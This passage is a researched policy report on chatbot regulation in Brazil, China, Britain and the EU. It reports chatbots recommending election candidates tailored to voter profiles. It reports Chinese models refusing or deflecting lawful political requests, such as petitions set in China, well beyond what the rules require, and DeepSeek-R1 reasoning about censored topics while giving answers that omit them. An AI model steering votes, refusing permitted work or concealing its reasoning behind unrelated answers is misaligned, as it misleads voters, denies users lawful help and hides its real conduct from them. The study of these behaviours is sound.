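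Outsiders cannot judge from the plan whether the safeguards work. The ordinance keeps safety test results confidential and lets companies withhold technical details, but it requires a published figure showing the overall result of each measure. In its table of measures, OpenAI has blacked out every entry in the column for monitoring and evidence of results. Nascimento (2026), in the opinion article *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil has a ban on recommendations but lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. The blacked-out column supports this point.

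### Chatbots during the campaign

Independent tests continued until the eve of the vote and suggest that the compliance plans did not end the problem. In ITS Rio's fourth round, in August, chatbots ranked candidates in 90% of cases, according to Terra. The round covered the presidency and the races for governor in all 26 states and the federal district. The result is not directly comparable with the 78% from May, because questions about governors made up much more of the August round.

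Federal prosecutors added ITS Rio's May report to the file of one of their proceedings, and Alves (2026), in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, credits the 90% finding jointly to the institute and the prosecutors. The article's headline describes all of these answers as violations. That is ITS Rio's reading of the rule, which a court could reject for lists that merely follow the polls.

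ITS Rio used new accounts with no history, so its tests cannot show how a chatbot responds when it has information about a voter. Ekō, an international corporate accountability group, tested this between 24 June and 1 July by creating three profiles of Brazilian voters with different political leanings and putting the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. In most cases the chatbots recommended a vote that matched the profile, according to *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), a Diário da Região editorial on the study. Grok suggested Lula to the progressive and Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative, and told the conservative that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with their profile.

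These are plain recommendations, and disputes about list order don't affect them. After Ekō's study, the newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found differences between the services (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*).

A much larger study, published in September, covered 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from six AI tools, including Google's AI Mode. It concluded that the tools suggest candidates and could influence voters, according to Panho (2026) in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*. This seems to conflict with the Fundação Getulio Vargas finding that chatbots avoid recommending a vote. Conversation length may explain part of the difference. The September study averaged about 11 answers per conversation, and a chatbot that declines at first may recommend a candidate when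 the user adds details about their views or keeps asking.

The ranking rule does not address every risk that researchers found. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, concluded that AI tools had reinforced distrust in the electoral system. Another part of Article 28 requires providers to take down false claims that discredit the voting machines, tell the user why, and allow an appeal, but the court wrote that duty for publications, not private answers.

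Providers have until 19 December to send the TSE a final report on what they did, including the results of each measure and any technical failures. They must publish everything they have not classified as confidential. These reports should be a better basis for judging the rule than the plans, unless the companies black out the results again.

### What voters gain and lose

The best argument for the ban is that chatbots advise huge numbers of people in private. When a television presenter endorses a candidate, rivals can hear it and respond, but they can't see what a chatbot tells a voter. A few companies, mostly foreign, could shift votes without intending to, and neither the court nor the candidates would know. The errors in the tests add to the concern because a confident recommendation may rest on false facts.

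Ekō's results support this argument less than they first appear to. A chatbot that tells a conservative to vote for the conservative candidate is probably not changing many minds. It works roughly like a voting advice questionnaire, such as the popular Wahl-O-Mat run by Germany's federal agency for civic education, which matches people's answers to party positions. But a questionnaire uses the same published positions for everyone, and a party can correct an error about itself before the questionnaire's release, while a chatbot's reasons can change from one conversation to the next.

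The rule may reduce the lawful information that voters get. In March, Meta AI had the best score on ranking, but when the researchers asked who was running for president, it said it had found no specific information about candidates. None of its answers referred to an official source, the press or a poll. A provider that wants to be certain its chatbot never ranks candidates can avoid the subject in the same way.

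The ban on "disfavouring" candidates, even indirectly, could do more damage than the ban on rankings. In Ekō's test, Meta AI wrongly said that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor jailed over the attempted coup. A correct answer about a politician's conviction is useful to voters, but it is also unfavourable to that politician. A court would probably not punish a chatbot for stating a fact, but a cautious company may avoid such answers rather than take the risk.

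Under the human rights test for limits on expression, the rule does well on its aim, since fair elections protect other people's rights. It does less well on precision. If specialists who studied the paragraph could not tell what its four verbs cover, providers cannot be sure either. The ban on recommending a vote is defensible as necessary because it is narrow and leaves voters free to ask about everything else. The bans on prioritising and indirect favour go further than the court's stated reason requires.

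A narrower rule could keep the first part and allow lists ordered by a stated neutral criterion, such as the alphabet. It could also expressly permit comparisons of candidates' programmes with links to the documents. Claude's answer in March to the question about the best president came close to this. It declined to name anyone, said that trying to influence the user's choice would be inappropriate, and offered to compare programmes, describe politicians' records or explain the electoral system. The user could still ask about any candidate.

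The court could also require chatbots to tell users when a refusal is due to the election rule. The resolution requires providers to give users their reasons for removing a post that attacks the voting system, but it doesn't require them to explain a refused answer.

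## China's legal duties and the refusals built into its models

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must assess what its model says and what it refuses, and then register the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Brazil's electoral court, by contrast, banned one kind of answer when chatbots were already in wide use, and only later asked companies how they would comply. China's duties cover every subject that the state treats as politically sensitive and are not limited to elections.

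### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in English under the same title. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a university or company that develops a model without offering it to that public.

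Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also prohibits content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, violent or obscene content, and "fake and harmful information". The article explicitly bans harming the nation's image, whereas the Indian government's lawyer had to stretch the law to argue that showing the nation "in a poor state" was unlawful.

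Article 9 of the Measures also makes a chatbot's provider responsible for its output as the producer of that content, so the provider has no safe harbour and cannot wait for a notice before acting. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. None of the Turkish, Indian or Brazilian rules prescribes retraining. Providers must also warn or suspend users who use the service for illegal activities, report them, and keep the records.

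Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Users can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but the Measures do not require a provider to tell users when the law is the reason for a refusal.

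### Registration

Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Providers must do both before release, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They describe the system as an extension of China's social media censorship, in which companies remove content and the CAC punishes those that remove too little.

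By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications built on already registered models had registered separately with local regulators. The CAC announced 48 more national filings for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April, which brings the total to 868. In Beijing, which has registered more models than any other city, officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

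Separate interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026 for services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to hold continuing emotional conversations with users, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). That month the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 products and cleared over six million items of illegal information in the first stage of a campaign against abuses in AI applications, according to the July 2026 AI newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree. These products outnumber the services and applications on the national and local lists by about ten to one, so most of them had probably never registered. According to the newsletter, China's state planning commission wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

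### What a model must refuse, and what it must answer

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out how to test a model, which the Measures do not do. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of it. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight repeat Article 4's prohibited content almost word for word, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical answers.

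The standard's assessment method uses three banks of test questions, which must cover every language the service supports and be updated at least once a month.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce risky content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
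| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

As written, the standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. It allows a model to answer at most 15 of 300 questions that call for a refusal, and to refuse at most 15 of 300 that call for an answer.

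That leaves many questions that a nervous provider would not want to answer but cannot call extreme, such as why so many people joined a particular protest. An honest answer might harm the nation's image, and a refusal counts against the 5% limit. A vague paragraph about the importance of social stability contains no listed risk and is not obviously a refusal, so it could pass all three tests. Under the standard, providers should also make answers helpful, but there is no pass rate for helpfulness, so the scoring rewards deflection, whether or not the drafters intended it.

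The standard's definition of "model-generated content" matters well beyond China. It covers the model's direct output before any other processing, and the 90% requirement applies to that output. A provider therefore cannot meet the requirement by filtering a model that readily produces forbidden text, and has to train the model itself to avoid such text. The standard also calls for filters, and its method includes a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

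The letter T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, and CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. But the standard is meant to support registration, which providers need. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the developers that helped draft the standard. The CAC has also audited models itself, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment finding cited by Pan and Xu. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

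### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate among the five foreign models, from OpenAI and Meta, was 2.8%. Three of the Chinese models and four of the foreign ones date from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by how the questions were worded.

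The researchers also treated completely wrong answers as a sign of censorship, but this evidence is weaker. Such answers made up 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses and 6% to 10% of the others', so the ranges overlap. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A developer is unlikely to have wanted that answer, but a model trained on almost no text about Liu might well produce it. Censorship of the Chinese internet could explain such a gap in the training data.

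Some of the refused requests are harmless. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### What DeepSeek thinks and does not say

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users of its programming interface can read both, which let researchers compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China.

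Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Most of these cases concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Questions about law enforcement, politics and history triggered suppression most often, and questions about technology and the environment never did.

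The keyword count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a strike without repeating the user's word for it. The researchers' 20 neutral comparison topics produced no failures, but a set that small would contain none about one time in ten even if neutral topics failed at the same 11% rate. The examples are more persuasive than the statistics, because their final answers plainly have nothing to do with the question.

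Qiu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, write answers from R1's reasoning. They treated V3's answers as what R1 would have said without suppression. Words such as "transparency" and "government" appeared in V3's answers and were often missing from R1's. So were "dimension", "objective" and "core", which suggests that some of the difference is only style. V3 is also a Chinese model with its own limits. The finding that R1 favours the vocabulary of state propaganda rests on words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are also common in corporate writing.

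The 1.9% seems inconsistent with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. Part of the reason is probably that a polite refusal would count among the 72, not the 12, if the reasoning before it had addressed the question. Pan and Xu's questions, many of them about dissidents and protests, were also more sensitive on average.

### Which requests they refuse

Because a high refusal rate does not show why a model refuses, Liu and colleagues compared each model's responses to requests that differed in one feature at a time. The requests are written as if from an ordinary citizen and cover 18 policies. A request about a tax reform names Suzhou and Chongqing in one version, Toronto and Vancouver in another, and the invented towns of Pinehill and Lakeside in a third. The only other difference between these versions is the word for the government. The citizen either supports or opposes the policy,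 and wants help either with organising other people or with researching and writing alone. All 216 combinations describe lawful, peaceful activity.

The researchers sent these requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B). The table shows how often each group openly refused.

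| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Changing a request's setting to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

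Asking for help with organising people raised the refusal rate by 27 points, while opposing the government raised it by only 15. Even among requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7% when the user wanted to mobilise others. The same change added only 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive, so organising alone was not the trigger. This resembles what Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found on Chinese social media in 2013, when censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together.

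The models are blunter than those censors were. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise others, even though they could tell the difference. When the researchers asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four always complied, and they correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers may refuse more than they need to in order to be safe, as any provider liable for its model's answers has reason to do. If a government tolerates some criticism because it reveals local grievances, these refusals deprive it of that information.

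In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models often deflected instead of refusing openly, for example by referring the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified reply. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap again but does not fully restore it. The Chinese figures are less firm than the English ones because two AI reviewers coded the answers and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements. Still, one would expect this shift from providers whose main tests limit how often a model may refuse questions about China.

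### Whether the law causes the refusals

Chinese law requires refusals, but none of these audits proves that the law causes the refusals seen in Chinese models. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish a causal link. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing models by country of origin cannot establish one, because Chinese and American models differ in training data, design and developers' choices as well as in applicable law.

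To compare Chinese and American models, the researchers matched 58 politically harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. But the study compared only eight models, and about a quarter of the ways to divide them into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Results depend so much on which American models a study includes that a headline comparison of "Chinese" and "American" refusal rates is not very informative.

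Training data is the most serious rival explanation for the refusals. A model trained on a censored internet gets less information about censored events and many official accounts of them. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English, where the data should be less one-sided. Refusals fell, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The test is not conclusive, since behavior learned in one language can carry over to another. A better argument against this explanation is that missing information should produce mistakes, not refusals. R1's reasoning also contained material that its answers left out, so in those cases the model did not lack the information.

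General caution cannot explain why a model helps with a petition in Canada and refuses the same petition in China, but caution about political organising in China might. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, though no Chinese law required them to. They may treat such organising as dangerous for the user. If Chinese models respond to requests in the same way, part of their 62-point gap between requests set in China and those set elsewhere is unrelated to Chinese regulation. Subtracting the American gap leaves about 39 points, a rough estimate of what remains for the law and the other explanations.

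Companies may also avoid politics for commercial reasons. Meta AI was blocking political questions in Brazil before any rule there required it. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and foreign models on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which is evidence against explaining the gap by differences in technology or in what users want. Companies may still simply want to stay out of trouble, although in China the trouble comes mainly from the state. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, also found differences in outlook among American models, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at users abroad, so companies under the same law evidently make different choices.

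ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that predates the Measures, refused far less often than the later ones. This could be a sign that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference equally well.

The documents are better evidence of regulation's effect than the statistics. The standard sets a 95% refusal rate for certain questions, and the CAC has reported that companies changed their systems during its campaign. A provider that follows the standard has to build refusals in, whatever its training data or commercial preferences. It seems safe to conclude that regulation causes a good part of the refusals. Nobody has measured how much it contributes to the excess refusals, such as the models' refusal to help with 42% of requests involving mere criticism. Because the Measures cover only services for the mainland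 public, researchers could investigate this by comparing a company's domestic version of a model with the version it offers abroad, or the same model before and after registration.

### How refusals cross borders

The Measures do not apply to users in Nairobi or Toronto, but some of the refusals reach them anyway. A provider's filters affect only its own service, while limits built into open weights are present in every copy, including copies inside products whose buyers have never heard of the developer. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unknowingly spread censorship this way.

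The audits only partly separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider's service. Four of Qiu and colleagues' 646 topics produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", which comes from DeepSeek's service, not the model. The 72 evasive answers look like the model's own behaviour, but DeepSeek has not explained whether any filter acts between the reasoning and the answer. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's inspection system as refusals, so their 86% figure may include both kinds.

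Researchers can test whether refusals are built into a model by downloading its weights, running them on a computer that the provider does not control, and asking the same questions there and on the provider's service. Refusals that occur in both places are in the weights, while those that occur only on the service come from its filter or instructions. A 2025 study by Ali Naseh and colleagues, which Ko (2026) summarises in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, examined R1 in roughly this way. It found that R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that developers had trained on its output, a process called distillation. This suggests that the refusals come from training, since a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not affect a model running on someone else's machine.

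Liu and colleagues cite their two open-weight models as further evidence, because these also refused more often when a request concerned China. But one of the two is Meta's Llama, the published figure is an average of both, and the 15-point gap is smaller than the one for the American models. The result shows that a model's weights can make it sensitive to China, but not that Chinese law caused this. The Chinese standard's focus on unprocessed output is a stronger reason to expect developers to build political limits into the weights.

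Outside China, such limits most affect people who ask about China, such as exiles, journalists and researchers. But the Chinese models also refused 24% of the requests set in foreign democracies, while the American models refused none.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in English and in traditional Chinese characters. Every Chinese model whose scores he highlights did badly, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a neutral account of the dispute could fail. The results are still good evidence that these models repeat Beijing's line or avoid the subject. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a sign that developers deliberately aim Beijing's position at foreign readers. The gap is poor evidence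 of that motive, because traditional characters are the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and questions written in them may lead a model to draw on Taiwanese text. For two other Chinese models, the difference between languages was a single question.

### Foreign chatbots in China

China can block foreign chatbots that do not comply. Under Article 20, the CAC must notify the relevant authorities when a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese rules, so that they can take "technical measures". China had already begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, six months before the Measures took effect. Blocking a service is much simpler than regulating domestic companies, because it requires no decision about which answers are acceptable.

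Foreign companies can also register. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published a list of seven approved AI services for smartphones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The others came from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. The regulator had not previously cleared any models made specifically for phones.

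Models that run on a phone fit neither of the usual categories, because the filter is on the device and not on a server. The standard requires the phone to check the model's output against a keyword library and to update that library whenever it goes online. It does not mention the phone's location, so the filter will keep working when the phone's owner travels abroad unless the manufacturer decides otherwise. The phone must also keep safety logs that it can upload or export, so even a private question asked offline can leave a record.

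## Whether British and European online safety law covers chatbots

China's rules name generative AI and make its providers responsible for whatever their models produce. Britain wrote its main online safety law in 2023 and the European Union in 2022, both mostly with social networks and search engines in mind. To use these laws against a chatbot, a regulator must first show that the chatbot is a service they cover. British and EU regulators have reached different conclusions on this, and some European courts have avoided the question by ruling on the developer directly.

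### The gap in the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, said in February 2026 that a chatbot falls outside it if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography (Ofcom, 2026).

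Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of the chatbot's output may fall outside it. The duties on illegal content apply to what users share with each other and to what they find in or through search results. If someone asks a chatbot how to end their life, these duties apply to advice it finds by searching the web but not to the same advice drawn from its training, and the person may not know which they received.

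How the Act applies to an AI-made image also depends on whether a user shares it. Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* says the Act treats an AI-made picture that a user posts on a social network like one that a person made. The duties on illegal content don't cover a picture that stays in a private chat. If that picture is pornographic, the provider only has to use age checks to keep children from seeing it.

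Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether a chatbot's output triggers the Act's duties, even inside a social network, when the provider itself controls the chatbot, as with Meta's AI accounts on Instagram. It also notes that a provider has no duty to act on content that does not meet the Act's definition of illegal content. That definition depends on criminal offences, many of which depend on intent. A person who writes "you should do it" to a suicidal friend may intend the friend's suicide, but a model has no intention that a court could examine, so someone has to decide whose state of mind counts.

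Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. A man who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph therefore commits an offence, but the service that generates the image may have no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent it.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

On 5 January 2026, Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images, and a week later it opened a formal investigation into X as a social network. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including assessing the risk of illegal content, taking proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and removing it swiftly. Grok's account posts its images publicly on X, so they raise the same questions as any other user's posts.

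Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own app and website, because the model made them without a web search and the Act's duties did not cover them. It could only consider whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography, and in February it was still deciding whether to open a case on that. The limits xAI announced in January did not apply to the app and website either, so people could most easily go on making the images there.

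The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, could investigate more broadly. On 3 February it opened an investigation into how both X and xAI developed and run Grok. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data lawfully, whether or not any resulting picture is ever posted.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced that its researchers would audit Grok's behaviour in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed.

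On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a verified age could see pornography in certain circumstances, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok that started the investigation. X fixed the problem at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom had still not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its view that X broke the law and give the company a chance to reply. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

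Nine months is much longer than the three weeks Indonesia took to block Grok, negotiate and unblock it. Some of the delay comes from a fairer procedure, in which X has a right to see the evidence and answer it. A decision that skipped this step would probably not survive a court challenge.

### Fines and court-ordered blocks

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can also ask a court for business disruption measures, which can require payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service or internet providers to block it in Britain. The court may order these measures only where they are appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom has said that the law sets a high bar and that it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely,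 given their effect on free expression.

Ofcom's staff find the court route slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that Ofcom can begin the process only while a service is in breach. If a site geo-blocks British users when Ofcom starts asking questions, Ofcom cannot begin the process while the block is in place, even if the site could easily reopen. Even an interim order needs almost as much evidence as a final one. He suggested that the committee consider allowing orders before a breach recurs and giving Ofcom a new power to require interim action from providers in urgent cases.

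The requirement of a continuing breach is a poor fit for chatbots. A provider can tighten a filter the day before a hearing and loosen it a month later, and the model may fail on one prompt in twenty throughout, so it is hard to say on which days the service was in breach. An interim instruction to the provider would fit the Grok case better than a block, because Ofcom could have asked for the image-editing function to be switched off for British users while it investigated. It would also let Ofcom disable a function on suspicion, so it would need the limits and safeguards that Griffiths mentions.

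Ofcom has got quicker results by negotiating over illegal hate and terrorist content. X made commitments about such content in May, and by October it had met its targets for reviewing users' reports faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), although Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the content. A target for review times is much easier to write and check than a target for a model's refusals would be.

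### The power to extend the Act

In February 2026, the UK government responded to the Grok episode by promising to "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the Act's duties on illegal content. In the same announcement, it said its criticism of the images had led to the function being removed. That takes too much credit, since several other governments were pressing X at the time.

On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the regulatory system, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives it the power to do that by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act.

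Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offences, the serious crimes that the Act singles out. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets a minister rewrite a statute. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) justifies the power by saying that evidence about which duties would work was not yet available, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long.

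The power covers any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of the service. This includes chatbots and probably a shop's website with a writing assistant for product reviews. The power doesn't seem to cover an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, since nobody is providing an internet service. The rules can apply to foreign providers if people in Britain can use the service and there is a material risk that its illegal content will cause them significant harm. The regulations can exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds, which the memorandum presents as the way to keep the regulations proportionate.

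The minister cannot use the power to change the Act's definition of harm, or to deal with lawful content that the government merely dislikes. For illegal content, though, the regulations could go further for chatbots than the Act does for social networks. Some duties on social networks cover only priority illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, while section 216A allows similar duties on AI providers for all illegal content.

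The government's consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. The government is asking which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The main reason for change, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), is that two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections because of how they work. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, and the Crime and Policing Act requires it to report on its progress by the end of 2026. The gap that Ofcom described in February will therefore last until at least a year after the Grok images appeared.

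### What an order under the Digital Services Act can demand

The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law, or the law of a member state where that law is compatible with EU law. Germany, for example, punishes people who disparage its federal president, while Ireland has no such offence. A post that does this is therefore illegal content under the Act in a German court but lawful in an Irish one.

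Under Article 9 of the Act, a court or authority that orders a provider to remove content must state the order's legal basis, the reasons for it, the location of the content, and how to challenge the order. The provider must tell the authority without undue delay whether and when it complied. The duty to comply and the penalty for ignoring the order come from the national law on which the order is based.

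According to the Act's preamble, an order should in principle take effect only in the country that issued it. That country's authority can extend the order if the content breaks EU law or if the authority considers that the rights at stake require a wider reach. A German order about the federal president should therefore apply only in Germany, while an order about images of child sexual abuse could apply across the EU.

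In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Facebook post that insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. It held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a host to remove the post worldwide, within the limits of international law. A national court can also order the host to remove posts with an equivalent meaning. The injunction must identify the elements that make a post equivalent, such as the person's name and the accusation, so that the host can search for them automatically and does not have to judge each post itself.

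This is the closest thing in EU case law to an order against a model's future answers. A provider could filter its chatbot's drafts for the same elements, but this would also block some accurate answers.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

These rules apply to a chatbot only if it is an intermediary service. The European Commission partly settled this question on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

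The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page in OpenAI's help centre, gives an average of 185.6 million users of ChatGPT search, meaning its online search features, for the six months to 30 September 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT, and the word "including" in its description suggests that the designation covers the whole product. If so, the duties extend to answers that involve no search. In Britain, those answers would fall outside the duties on illegal content.

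Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the three services must comply by January 2027, so ChatGPT's new duties do not yet apply. OpenAI will have to assess the service's systemic risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks listed in the Act include the spread of illegal content, effects on elections, harm to minors, and harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression and information. In principle, OpenAI must therefore also assess the risk that ChatGPT refuses too much.

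The designation does not make OpenAI a host for its model's answers, or decide who is liable for them. A company can count as a search engine for risk assessments and still be the author of a paragraph its model wrote. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that only the Commission's supervision over the coming months will answer many of the questions the designation raises. One of them must be how far Article 9 applies, because an order has to identify a specific item and, under the Act's idea of a search engine, that item is on somebody else's website.

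Chatbots that have fewer users or never search the web get little attention under this approach, and the heaviest duties do not apply to them. A chatbot that does not let users share content and relies only on its own weights may not be an intermediary at all. The EU has a gap much like the British one, but it is harder to see because EU law covers the best-known chatbot.

### The Commission's case about Grok

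The Commission has not designated Grok as a service in its own right, but has dealt with it through X, which is a very large online platform. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. More than half of them would have had to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold alone.

The European Commission first asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, after the chatbot had written antisemitic posts that summer, according to IT-Online. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. The case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require X to assess and reduce the risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok before the images spread. A fine under the Act can reach 6% of a company's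 worldwide turnover.

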